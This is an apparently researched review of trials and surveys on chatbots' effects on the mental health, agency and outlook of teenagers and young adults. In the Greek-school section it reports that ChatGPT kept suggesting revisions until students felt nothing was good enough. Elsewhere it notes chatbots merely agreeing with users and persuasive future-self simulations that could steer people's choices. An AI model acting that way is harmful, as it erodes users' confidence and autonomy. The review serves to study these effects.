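The 147 participants were aged 20 to 74, with an average age of 38. For three weeks, 44 used ChatMind, a generative AI app that helps people identify a problem and find a small step towards solving it. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. The remaining 43 received nothing until the trial ended.

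Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. Both effects are close to half a standard deviation but smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta cites as the smallest clinically important change. Anxiety, well-being and the effect of depression on daily life did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points on the main depression score. This doesn't show that they work equally well, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. Dropout adds to the uncertainty. According to the paper's text, 92 participants completed the final survey, but its table of participants implies 71.

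Still, the result suggests that a therapy app's special design may not account for everything its users gain. Users of both chatbots put a problem into words, set aside time for it and expect to feel better. The participants also used ChatGPT in an unusual way, in short, scheduled sessions and as if it were a therapist. A teenager who opens it at 2 a.m. after an argument may have a very different experience.

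### Four weeks of ordinary ChatGPT use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied ChatGPT use closer to everyday life. The MIT Media Lab ran the trial with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and employed four of the 11 authors. The 981 participants were adults, with an average age of 39.9, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

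OpenAI says the aim was to find out how platform features and types of use affect people. The researchers therefore randomly assigned both the form of the chatbot and the topic of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Participants were given a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, or a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology, or they could discuss anything they liked. Nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot.

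Participants decided for themselves how long to chat beyond the minimum. This makes the last row of the table below a different kind of evidence from the first three:

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | How people came to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Random assignment |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Random assignment |
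| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | Random assignment |
| More minutes a day | +0.03 | +0.10 | Own choice |

All these coefficients are statistically significant, but loneliness differed between assigned groups by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

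Even the first three rows are not purely randomized comparisons, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which the assigned chatbot affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Chatting time may therefore be a mediator, as loneliness may be in the Ontario survey, so the figures may not show the total effect of giving someone a voice chatbot.

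The last row shows a correlation between heavier use and greater loneliness and dependence. Heavier users also socialized less with other people. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for confounders that arose during the month, such as a breakup.

In the Kai trial, by contrast, students who sent more messages improved more. This result has the same weakness, because students who find a chatbot helpful may keep writing to it, while those who feel no better may stop. Researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use to learn what heavier use does.

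Across all the ChatGPT groups, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain these declines.

The trial also included little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. In the US phone records, the heaviest young user averaged 172.5 minutes a day. The trial is therefore weak evidence about teenagers who spend hours a day with a chatbot, or about companion chatbots, which most of the participants had never used.

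### Harms that are too rare for these trials

No serious adverse events occurred among the 336 Kai users, and only four had a brief increase in distress, compared with five in group therapy. But a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. If each user independently has a probability *p* of a serious event, the chance that none of *n* users has one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

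$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Kai, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9% (3 / 336). At the top of that range, about 9,000 in every million users would have a serious event. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, researchers would need to observe 30,000 users without a serious event.

Serious events also happen to people who don't use chatbots, which makes a harmful effect even harder to detect. Suppose 0.1% of students without the chatbot had a psychiatric emergency during a trial and the chatbot doubled that to 0.2%. Researchers would need about 23,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

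The 0.9% limit applies only to people like those in the trial. Shoshani and colleagues excluded anyone with acute suicidality, psychosis or a severe psychiatric disorder, and anyone already in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. Teenagers who confide in chatbots are often at higher risk. In the English school survey, for example, use for mental health support was more common among students who had self-harmed. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots with no clinician supervising, so the trial provides little evidence about the severe harms reported from unsupervised products.

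Averages can hide less dramatic harm as well. If 95% of users improve by 0.2 standard deviations and 5% get worse by a full standard deviation, the average still improves by 0.14 standard deviations.

*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review, covers trials with university students in which programs lasted from about seven days to 16 weeks. These programs were also too short to reveal any slow harms, such as a chatbot gradually replacing friends over a year or two.

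### Why 13-year-olds may respond differently

Some of the Flourish students were probably 18 or 19, so the results may apply fairly well to the oldest teenagers, but they are much weaker evidence about 13-year-olds. Kai has had younger users, but *Adolescents’ Well-being While Using a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* (Vertsberger, Naor and Winsberg, 2022) followed adolescents who had chosen to use it, so the study had no randomized comparison.

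Motivation is probably the biggest difference. The students in the Kai trial were distressed, wanted help and wrote about 1,600 words a week to the chatbot. In the American school pilot, the students who answered after a month had chatted for about 16 minutes in total. A 13-year-old whose teacher introduces an app in class may never use it enough to benefit as Kai's users did.

Younger teenagers also have less power to act on advice. A university student who is unhappy with a flatmate can move out, but a 13-year-old whose parents fight every night can't leave home, and one who is being bullied usually has to go back to the same classroom the next morning. In such cases, a chatbot may help most by getting an adult involved.

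University students can use Kai or Flourish without their parents or teachers knowing, except in an emergency. But teenagers may write less openly if they expect a chatbot to alert an adult, which was already a concern in the American school pilot.

The exercises may be harder at 13. Many ask users to notice a thought, question it and replace it with a more balanced one, which takes practice in reflecting on one's own thoughts. Younger users may also be less able to recognise when a chatbot is wrong or merely agreeing with them. But coping habits may be easier to change at 13 than at 23, so a well-designed program could do more good at that age.

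Some outcomes also mean different things for these participants than for teenagers. The Flourish trial ran in the autumn term, when many students may have been new to campus and looking for friends, so the timing favored an app that suggests talking to people. In the ChatGPT trial, 38% of participants were married and nearly half had full-time jobs. A change in how much these adults socialized is a poor guide to what would happen to a 13-year-old.

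## Agency and future orientation: simulated future selves and creative work with AI

The Flourish app slightly raised students' resilience, but few chatbot trials measure agency or future orientation. The main exceptions are experiments in which young adults talk to an AI version of their older selves. Immediately afterwards, participants feel more connected to their future selves and, in the largest experiment, less anxious, but they don't become measurably more optimistic. None of these experiments included anyone under 18. Teenagers appear mainly in studies of creative work and of attitudes to AI. These studies record teenagers' enjoyment and opinions but don't measure change.

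### How Future You works

Future self-continuity is the sense of connection a person feels to their later self. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires about how similar the future self seems to the present one, how vividly a person can picture it and how positively they see it. People who score higher tend to save more money, do better in their studies and have better mental health.

Researchers had already tried to strengthen this connection with letters and virtual reality, but letters demand imagination and virtual reality demands a headset. Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024), in *Future You*, describe a website that needs neither. It works in four steps:

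1. The user answers questions about their life so far, including the people who matter most to them, a turning point, a low point and something they are proud of. They then describe the career, finances, family and daily life they would like at the age of 60.
2. The user uploads a photograph, and image-editing software adds wrinkles and white hair.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5 in this version, turns the answers into an invented life history. In the paper's example, a user hopes to teach biology at a high school in Boston. The model expands this into a retired teacher's memories of helping a struggling student pass and taking a class to a nature reserve.
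4. The user chats with this character, whose profile picture is the aged photograph. It introduces itself, mentions that the future may turn out differently and uses phrases such as "when I was your age". After 16 messages, a button appears for users who want to finish.

Users know they are talking to a simulation. But the researchers' instructions to the model largely determine how the simulated life turned out, because they describe the 60-year-old as "successful" in the chosen career and able to "give definitive advice". A 20-year-old who is afraid of failing her nursing course will therefore hear from a successful nurse. This may make her future feel closer, but the good news alone might also calm her, whoever it came from.

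### The 2024 experiment

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 adults aged 18 to 30 online and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. The average age was 25. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- The Future You group (73 people) answered the life questions and talked to their future self for 10 to 30 minutes.
- The ordinary chatbot group (103) talked to a generic virtual assistant.
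- The life questions group (76) answered the same questions as the first group but did not chat.
- The surveys-only group (92) just filled in the questionnaires that everyone completed before and after.

The table shows the average change in each group on scales from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Future You | Ordinary chatbot | Life questions | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
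| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Agency | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

Anxiety fell significantly more in the Future You group than in the two groups that did not chat. It also fell more than in the ordinary chatbot group, but that difference was just short of significance (p = 0.059). Future self-continuity rose significantly more with Future You than in all three other groups, so this effect seems to be specific to chatting with a simulated future self. Still, people who only answered the life questions gained about half as much, which suggests that thinking about one's hopes for the age of 60 produces part of the gain without any AI.

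The groups did not differ significantly in optimism, positive emotions, feeling overwhelmed, self-esteem, self-reflection or how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. For agency, the only significant difference was between the ordinary-chatbot and surveys-only groups. (The paper's text gives the surveys-only group's change as +0.12, but only −0.12 fits the reported p-value.) The experiment therefore provides no evidence that meeting a simulated older self makes people feel more able to act.

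The rise in future self-continuity is also hard to interpret. The researchers designed the character to point out similarities between its goals and the user's, so some users who then rated their 60-year-old self as more similar to them may simply have been describing the character.

A smaller concern is that the groups may have lost people unevenly. The two groups that answered the long life questions ended up with 149 people in total and the other two with 195, so more people may have quit or been excluded where the task was longer. If the least interested left, the remaining Future You users would be unusually receptive. The published anxiety statistics also imply 380 participants, not 344.

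### Text, voice or a talking face

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to an earlier study of the same name, tested whether a more lifelike future self has a larger effect. In the study, 92 US adults aged 18 to 40 talked to an AI for about 7 to 10 minutes. Three groups talked to a simulation of themselves 30 years older, presented as a text chatbot, a voice cloned from their own, or an aged photograph that moved its lips and spoke in the cloned voice. A fourth group talked to a generic chatbot with a neutral voice.

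After adjustment for starting scores, future self-continuity was 0.60 to 0.76 points higher with the three future selves than with the generic chatbot. The three formats did not differ significantly, which would favor text because it is much cheaper than an animated face. But with only 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for one format.

Albrecht and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in anxiety, motivation or any other emotion they compared, or on a hope scale that covers agency and the pursuit of goals. These results don't support another claim in their summary, that all three versions improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the generic chatbot.

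The claim seems to come from looking at each group separately. Hope rose significantly in all three future-self groups, by 0.33 to 0.37 points, and did not change significantly in the generic chatbot group. These results alone don't show that the groups differed. If one group gains 0.35 points and another 0.20, the first gain may be statistically significant and the second not, even though the 0.15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers have to test the difference between groups directly, and here it was not significant.

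Albrecht and colleagues also report that the newer language model in this version, Claude 4, scored 40.8% higher than GPT-3.5 overall. However, the models talked to five simulated users and another AI model gave the scores, so no people took part in that comparison.

The human participants who found the conversation more persuasive gained more future self-continuity (r = 0.39). They rated both in the same sitting, so general enthusiasm could explain the link. If persuasion does drive the effect, it creates a problem for agency. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a system that is good at making a particular future feel like one's own could also steer people towards a future they would not have chosen.

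### Letters from three years ahead

In *Letters from Future Self*, Jeon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI improves on an exercise that people can do alone. They recruited 36 students and recent graduates in South Korea, aged 20 to 27, who were all deciding what career to pursue. Everyone wrote a letter to the person they expected to be in three years. Then 12 participants wrote the reply themselves, 12 received a reply written by GPT-4o in the role of their future self, and 12 chatted with an AI future self for about 15 minutes.

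All three groups improved, and none improved significantly more than the others. The averages for all 36 participants, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Outcome | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of the future | 4.00 | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| Clear career goals | 4.44 | 5.18 | 5.14 |
| Career stress (lower is better) | 3.68 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| Future self-continuity | 5.19 | 5.69 | 5.33 |
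| Self-efficacy | 5.08 | 5.52 | 5.33 |

Self-efficacy, the belief that one can achieve what one sets out to do, is close to agency. Much of the gain in self-efficacy and future self-continuity had faded within a week, while the other three improvements mostly lasted. This makes the Future You results harder to rely on, because those experiments changed future self-continuity most clearly but measured it only minutes after the conversation.

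With 12 people in each group, the study could detect only a very large difference between AI and self-written replies. Everyone also did some version of the exercise, so the study can't show how much they would have changed without it. Still, those who received an AI letter were more satisfied than people in either of the other groups, and more immersed in their imagined future than those who chatted (6.50 against 4.50).

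The interviews help explain this. People who wrote their own replies said they reflected deeply but found it hard to imagine a job they had never done, and one worried about producing a "rosy fantasy". The AI letters supplied details about the job. Several people who chatted with the AI asked it to predict their careers, which it had no way of doing.

### From feeling connected to making plans

None of these three studies recorded whether participants later planned more or acted differently. After reading the AI's letter, one participant in the Korean study resolved in the laboratory to study hard and pass an exam that year, but the study did not record whether they did. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that envisioning the future may not be enough to make people pursue their goals.

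Studies of simulated future selves can measure what people do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. In another, convicted offenders who met an aged version of themselves in virtual reality drank less and overspent less a week later. Neither study used a generative chatbot. An equivalent study with teenagers could track course choices, applications or attendance for a few months.

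The results for young adults also may not apply to teenagers. A 25-year-old usually has some idea of a career, whereas a 13-year-old may want to be a vet one month and a footballer the next. Talking to a simulated 60-year-old self who is a contented vet might help the 13-year-old take the future seriously, or it might make a passing idea feel settled. The experiments don't show which is more likely. For teenagers, a future self who describes several possible lives, including some that went wrong, seems safer than one who gives "definitive advice".

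### Stories, images and songs about the future

Teenagers can also explore a possible future by making something about it. *Using Generative AI to Co-Design Digital Mental Health Interventions With Adolescents* (Dallison, Moffett and colleagues, 2025) describes two day-long workshops held in April 2023 with 23 adolescents aged 15 to 19 in rural South Africa. All had used Kuamsha, a therapy app, in an earlier trial for adolescents with depression, and 22 had never tried generative AI. In small groups, they wrote stories with ChatGPT, made images with Midjourney and composed music with Soundful, which lets users choose a genre, key and speed from menus.

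Fourteen of the 23 participants put their own identities and hopes into what they made. One, who wanted to be an IT specialist, asked for a story on that subject and felt inspired because the character's dream came true. Another, who hoped to become a model after leaving school, asked for pictures of Miss Universe. Twenty described the work as enjoyable and engaging, and 21 said making music improved their mood.

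These figures show that the adolescents were engaged, but not that AI changed their mood, hope or agency. Dallison and colleagues did not take measurements before and after the workshop, and the people who ran it also led the group discussions in which participants gave their opinions. Spending a Saturday with friends, lunch and attentive adults might have lifted the participants' mood even without AI.

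Eighteen of the adolescents also needed help writing prompts, partly because the tools did not work well in Xitsonga, the local language. Thirteen noticed cultural bias in the results, which is a weakness in a tool for picturing one's own future. One asked for village houses and got buildings quite unlike those at home. Facilitators had to teach participants to add words such as "African" or "Black" to get people who looked like them.

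Participants preferred the AI images to those in Kuamsha, and most preferred the AI music. Opinions on the stories were more mixed, and about a quarter recalled that the Kuamsha stories taught lessons that ChatGPT's stories did not. An activity can therefore be more engaging than a therapy app but include less therapeutic content.

The best way to test whether AI adds anything to art-making is to compare it with ordinary art-making. *Technology-Integrated Art Therapy* (Goldner, Szyfer Lipinsky and Salomon-Gimmon, 2026) reviewed 47 studies, including a 10-week trial by Shang and He with 120 people born between 1995 and 2009. In that trial, AI-assisted painting did not reduce anxiety significantly more than ordinary painting. This doesn't prove that the two work equally well, but it gives a school that has paint and paper little reason to buy software. The participants also varied widely in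 age, from about 15 or 16 to about 30 when the results appeared in 2025.

In one trial in the review, art therapy with Midjourney and ChatGPT improved some symptoms of depression more than traditional art therapy did, but the 60 participants were older adults with mild cognitive impairment, with an average age of 66.

The review also covers very small studies of teenagers who used ordinary drawing software. In one, digital tools reduced three teenagers' anxiety about their artistic skill. In another, four girls aged 13 to 15 who had experienced trauma created digital images over ten weekly therapy sessions, and their later images expressed more agency and hope. The girls had a therapist throughout and there was no comparison group, so the software may have contributed very little. Goldner and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited and varied to show that technology makes art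 therapy more effective.

### What teenagers expect of AI

Teenagers' attitudes to AI are a separate matter from the effects of using it. A girl who has never used a chatbot may expect AI to take the job she wants, and a boy who uses one every day may feel hopeful because his family is doing well. Surveys of attitudes still matter for future orientation, because a teenager who expects AI to eliminate a career may stop working towards it.

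In the Pew survey, more American teenagers expected AI to affect their own lives positively than negatively, but about half gave neither answer. In a July 2026 survey by Britebound, a US non-profit that promotes career education, 45% of respondents were unsure how AI will affect jobs and society. Uncertainty is reasonable when a technology changes this fast, and it shouldn't be counted as pessimism.

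Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, studied 109 students aged 16 at three Greek high schools. They spent about eight hours over three days learning about ChatGPT and using it, for example to write a CV for a summer job, summarise a video and produce a quiz on a difficult subject. They also saw it give confident wrong answers. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires about their attitudes and worries.

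Sivenas reports higher concern about AI replacing jobs than about learning to use AI. The averages were 4.07 and 3.09 on scales from 1 to 7. But 4 is the midpoint, so the typical student was neither worried nor unworried about replacement. The label "job replacement" is also misleading. Of the three statements behind that score, one is about AI replacing humans, one is about AI making people dependent and one is about AI making people lazier. Laziness worried the students most (4.46), slightly more than replacement did (4.37). (The averages for the three statements imply an overall score of about 4.3, not 4.07, but that is still close to the midpoint.)

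The students liked AI moderately, and how much they liked it was almost unrelated to how much they worried (r = −0.05). The 34 who had used ChatGPT before the lessons had more positive attitudes than the others but were not significantly less anxious. Using ChatGPT may have improved their attitudes, or students who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it. The study also can't show whether the lessons changed how worried students were, because they answered only once, at the end.

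To find out whether using AI changes teenagers' outlook, researchers would have to assign some classes to use it and others not to, and ask both groups about their plans and hopes beforehand and several months later. Even a large drop in worry about AI would not show that their outlook had changed, since a student can stop worrying about AI and still have no idea what to do after school.

### Directing a tool or being replaced by it

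When teenagers discuss AI among themselves, they often argue about how much of the work should remain their own. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 11,083 posts about AI from r/teenagers, a Reddit forum, written between January 2023 and July 2026. The main subject was everyday and social use in 36.8% of the posts, creativity in 14.1% and schoolwork in 12.0%. The odds that a post was mainly about future opportunities and human roles rose by 29% a year.

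Language models sorted the posts into themes, and people checked the process. The forum's users may not all be teenagers, and people who are annoyed or excited are more likely to post than those who don't care. The posts therefore show the kinds of experience teenagers describe, but not how common they are.

In posts about school, AI seemed acceptable when it corrected a student's language or helped with a calculation, because the student still did the thinking, but not when it wrote the whole assignment. It is hard to feel in charge of one's work if trying hard brings no credit. One student complained of being stressed because "I actually am trying" while everybody else in the class used AI. Another had written an essay without help and was accused of using AI because the essay contained an em dash.

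Posters judged art in much the same way. One accepted AI for references and effects but objected to people who "fully generate art with no effort". Posters often had mixed views of the future too. A teenager who found AI "INSANELY helpful" for studying still questioned how it would affect jobs, and another thought that some activities "shouldn't be automated".

The South African adolescents judged their own work more generously. One said "I am the producer" of a song, although making it had mostly meant choosing from menus. Participants generally considered this acceptable because they had selected the genre and settings themselves. A teenager may therefore feel ownership after making a few choices they care about, even if a stranger would see almost no effort in the result. Most participants thought generating images was wrong, however, because it could harm artists. Feeling in control is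 also different from becoming more capable. One participant disliked ChatGPT's stories because "it does the whole job for me", and felt there was nothing to learn from them.

In the Greek interviews, many of the 36 students had seen ChatGPT make things up and decided to use it only for subjects they already knew something about, so that they could check the answers. This keeps students in charge, but it also means they go without AI in unfamiliar subjects, where they need the most help. Seven students still expected ChatGPT to give them new knowledge and did not question what it produced.

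Eleven of the 36 students described a less obvious way AI can undermine agency. Most of them had asked ChatGPT for feedback on their own work, and it kept suggesting revisions until they felt that nothing they wrote would ever be "good enough". They could stop using the chatbot whenever they liked, but they had lost confidence in their own judgement that a piece of work was finished. Unlike a teacher, who eventually hands back a marked essay, a chatbot will suggest another change every time a student asks.

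## An experiment on chatbots that talk like a friend

Many chatbots talk like a supportive friend. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 react to this style. Most preferred it, and those who did were on average more anxious and had worse family relationships than those who preferred a plainer chatbot. However, the adolescents only read scripts, so the experiment can't show whether friendly chatbots are good or bad for them.

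### Two answers to the same problem

The adolescents, whose average age was 13, and one parent of each read two short conversations in random order. In both conversations, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and a chatbot encourages the student to tell the group how that felt.

One chatbot uses a relational style, expressing feelings, closeness and commitment to the user. It first says that being ignored is the worst and must have hurt, then asks if the student wants to talk about it. The other uses a transparent style, making clear that it is a machine and keeping to an informational tone. It says that the situation sounds challenging and that, although AI has no feelings, it knows being ignored can upset students of that age.

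The scripts differ in more than the chatbot's honesty about being a machine. The transparent chatbot mentions its lack of feelings only once, but it mostly sounds impersonal the rest of the time and gives more advice. The students' lines differ too. The student talking to the relational chatbot has had an "awful" day and thanks it, while the other student's day "wasn't good". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of leaving out the reminder that the chatbot has no feelings.

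*CompanionSim* (2026), in which people in the United States rated chatbot conversations, suggests that reminding people that a chatbot is an AI lowers both their liking for it and one form of trust. When chatbots behaved like companions, women liked them slightly less, and men's ratings did not change significantly.

### Ratings and preferences

The adolescents rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. The last column below is calculated from the published averages:

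| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues report that helpfulness was the only rating on which the two styles did not differ significantly (p = 0.082). This is hard to believe, because the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which they report as significant. In a simple comparison of each adolescent's two ratings, the test statistic *t* is the average gap divided by its standard error. The individual gaps can't have a standard deviation larger than the two ratings' standard deviations added together, so even in the worst case:

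$$t \geq \frac{0.41}{(1.04 + 1.14)/\sqrt{276}} \approx 3.1$$

That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The discrepancy probably comes from the researchers' adjustment for characteristics such as age. Unless researchers rescale the ages first, this type of analysis can test the gap for an imaginary participant aged zero. The adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, which weakens the paper's argument that a transparent style doesn't make a chatbot less helpful.

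When asked which chatbot they would rather talk to, 66.8% of adolescents chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% thought them equally good. These figures leave out 27 adolescents who wanted neither and four who weren't sure; with them included, about 60% chose the relational chatbot. Pilyoung Kim recalls in a Children and Screens podcast interview, *The Costs of Youth Attachment to AI Companions*, that some who preferred the transparent chatbot found the other one "too creepy".

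Parents were more cautious than adolescents, but 53.4% chose the relational chatbot for their child, and 28.8% chose the transparent one. Part of the difference between parents and adolescents may come from the questionnaire. The parents' version described the options as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot, while the adolescents' version called them only Chatbot A and Chatbot B.

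### Who preferred the relational chatbot

Kim and colleagues then compared adolescents by preference. The scores below come from standard questionnaires on which the average young person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10:

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 | −0.53 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 | 0.42 |
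| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 | 0.64 |

These differences are roughly medium-sized. Chatbot preference accounted for about 5% of the variation in family relationships and in anxiety, and about 3% in stress. The only significant difference in peer relationships was that adolescents who liked both chatbots equally scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than those who preferred the relational one. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups, and the evidence for a difference in social isolation was borderline.

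The paper describes the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. But two-thirds of the group preferred it, and their anxiety was almost exactly average for their age. The roughly 35 adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual ones, since they were much calmer than average. It may be more accurate to say that most young people like a friendly chatbot and that a few contented ones can do without it. Parents provided the family and peer scores, so those scores show how parents saw these relationships.

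Everyone read both scripts, so differences between the scripts can explain why one chatbot got higher ratings, but not why some adolescents were more anxious than others. The link between anxiety and preference therefore shows which adolescents are drawn to the relational style, but not how it affects them. An anxious girl's preference for the friendly chatbot doesn't indicate whether a month of using it would make her calmer or help her avoid her classmates.

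Earlier chatbot use could also have shaped these preferences, since 58% of the adolescents had tried a companion app. Most of the links held after the researchers adjusted for earlier use, though the link with stress weakened. The adjustment did not account for how much each adolescent had used the apps.

### Anthropomorphism and age

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), it depends on the machine's appearance and conversational ability, and perhaps on how much the user wants company. This fits a trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), in which people who wanted to connect with others anthropomorphised the chatbot more. Using the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social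 health.

Kim told Children and Screens that chatbots encourage anthropomorphism when they use a child's name, remember earlier conversations or say things like "I miss you". Children can react to these cues even when they know they are talking to a machine. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The share was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

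The adolescents in the experiment rated the chatbot's human-likeness on scales between paired descriptions, such as "machine-like" and "human-like", or "communicates poorly" and "communicates clearly". A 14-year-old could give a chatbot top marks because it writes well, so a high rating is weak evidence of a mistaken belief about what the chatbot is.

Researchers often assume that younger adolescents anthropomorphise more, and Kim and colleagues cite several papers in support. One is *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025), a survey of 303 Belgian adolescents with an average age of 15.9. The younger ones were more likely to have used Snapchat's My AI and reported more positive feelings after using it. These findings fit the assumption, but the survey didn't measure anthropomorphism, and younger adolescents tend to report more positive feelings in general.

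More direct tests mostly find no such pattern:

- Kim and colleagues found no link between age and anthropomorphism in their own sample, although the younger adolescents did trust the relational chatbot slightly more.
- Pan, Xu and Ward, in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19. Age was unrelated to their general tendency to anthropomorphise and to how much they thought AI could feel. They rated AI's capacity to feel at 2.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.7 for humans.
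- Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities*, analyzed posts on three Reddit forums about AI companions and found that adults anthropomorphised chatbots more than teenagers did. People who post there are probably more attached to chatbots than most users, though.

The best evidence that age affects how human a machine seems comes from younger children and physical machines such as robots. But *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* found no link between children's age and the human qualities they attributed to an AI bot. The authors suggest that children may take longer to distinguish humans from machines when the machines have no body. This evidence does not clearly show that a 12-year-old is more likely than a 17-year-old to treat a chatbot as human, though the 12-year-old may be less able to judge its advice.

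### From a script to a month of conversations

The adolescents read somebody else's conversation for a minute or two, which is very different from using a chatbot. They couldn't type in their own problem, come back the next day or grow tired of repeated praise for their bravery. The problem in the conversation was also mild, so the results may not apply to a teenager who is thinking about self-harm. Kim and colleagues didn't follow up with the participants, so they can't say whether anyone's preference lasted.

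Preferences may well change with use. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, participants chatted with an AI as they would with a friend for several days, and kept a journal for comparison. After the friendly conversations, they found the chatbot slightly more lifelike, but did not like it significantly more or find it significantly more human-like.

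*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the same chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's warmth in small steps by directly changing the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

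On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. People liked a moderately warm version best.

Users of the warm versions felt better understood (by 10.3 points) and sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points). This sadness, a sign of attachment, grew over the month even as they found the chatbot less engaging. Their mood was slightly better just after each conversation, but after four weeks warmth had made no measurable difference to their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to their social health.

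The experiment is good evidence that a month of short daily conversations with a warm chatbot neither helps nor harms the average adult much more than the same conversations with a cold one. It is weaker evidence about teenagers and heavy users.

### The missing experiment with teenagers

To find out how the relational style affects teenagers' well-being, researchers would have to assign some teenagers to use a chatbot that has it. A good trial would test four versions of one chatbot, with a warm or neutral tone and with or without regular reminders that it is an AI. This would separate the effect of warmth from that of the reminders. All four versions would give the same advice and have the same safeguards. A fifth group of teenagers would carry on with their usual habits.

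The researchers would measure the teenagers' mood, loneliness, dependence on AI and time with friends at the start, after a school term and some months later. They would also ask the teenagers whether they had told another person about their problems.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each side of a comparison needs about this many people:

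$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 teenagers on each side of the comparison. Four chatbot groups of about 800 each would be enough to compare all the warm versions with all the neutral ones. Finding out whether warmth affects distressed teenagers differently would take about four times as many people, if the effect of warmth also differed by 0.1 between the two halves of the sample.

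Ethics boards would not allow a trial that encouraged intense attachment, but they might allow a closely monitored trial of moderate warmth, which teenagers already get from ordinary products. The typical model released in 2025 was mildly warm on the scale that Kirk and colleagues used.

### Should a chatbot for teenagers be warm?

The best argument for warmth is that a distressed teenager may reveal more to a chatbot that seems to care. *Determinants of rural middle school students' adoption of AI chatbots* argues that adolescents who feel understood are more likely to share private thoughts, especially where human help is scarce or stigmatized. A boy who would never tell his parents he is being bullied might tell a friendly chatbot, which could then help him plan how to tell them. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) reports that one in four young people who discussed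 such problems with AI sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

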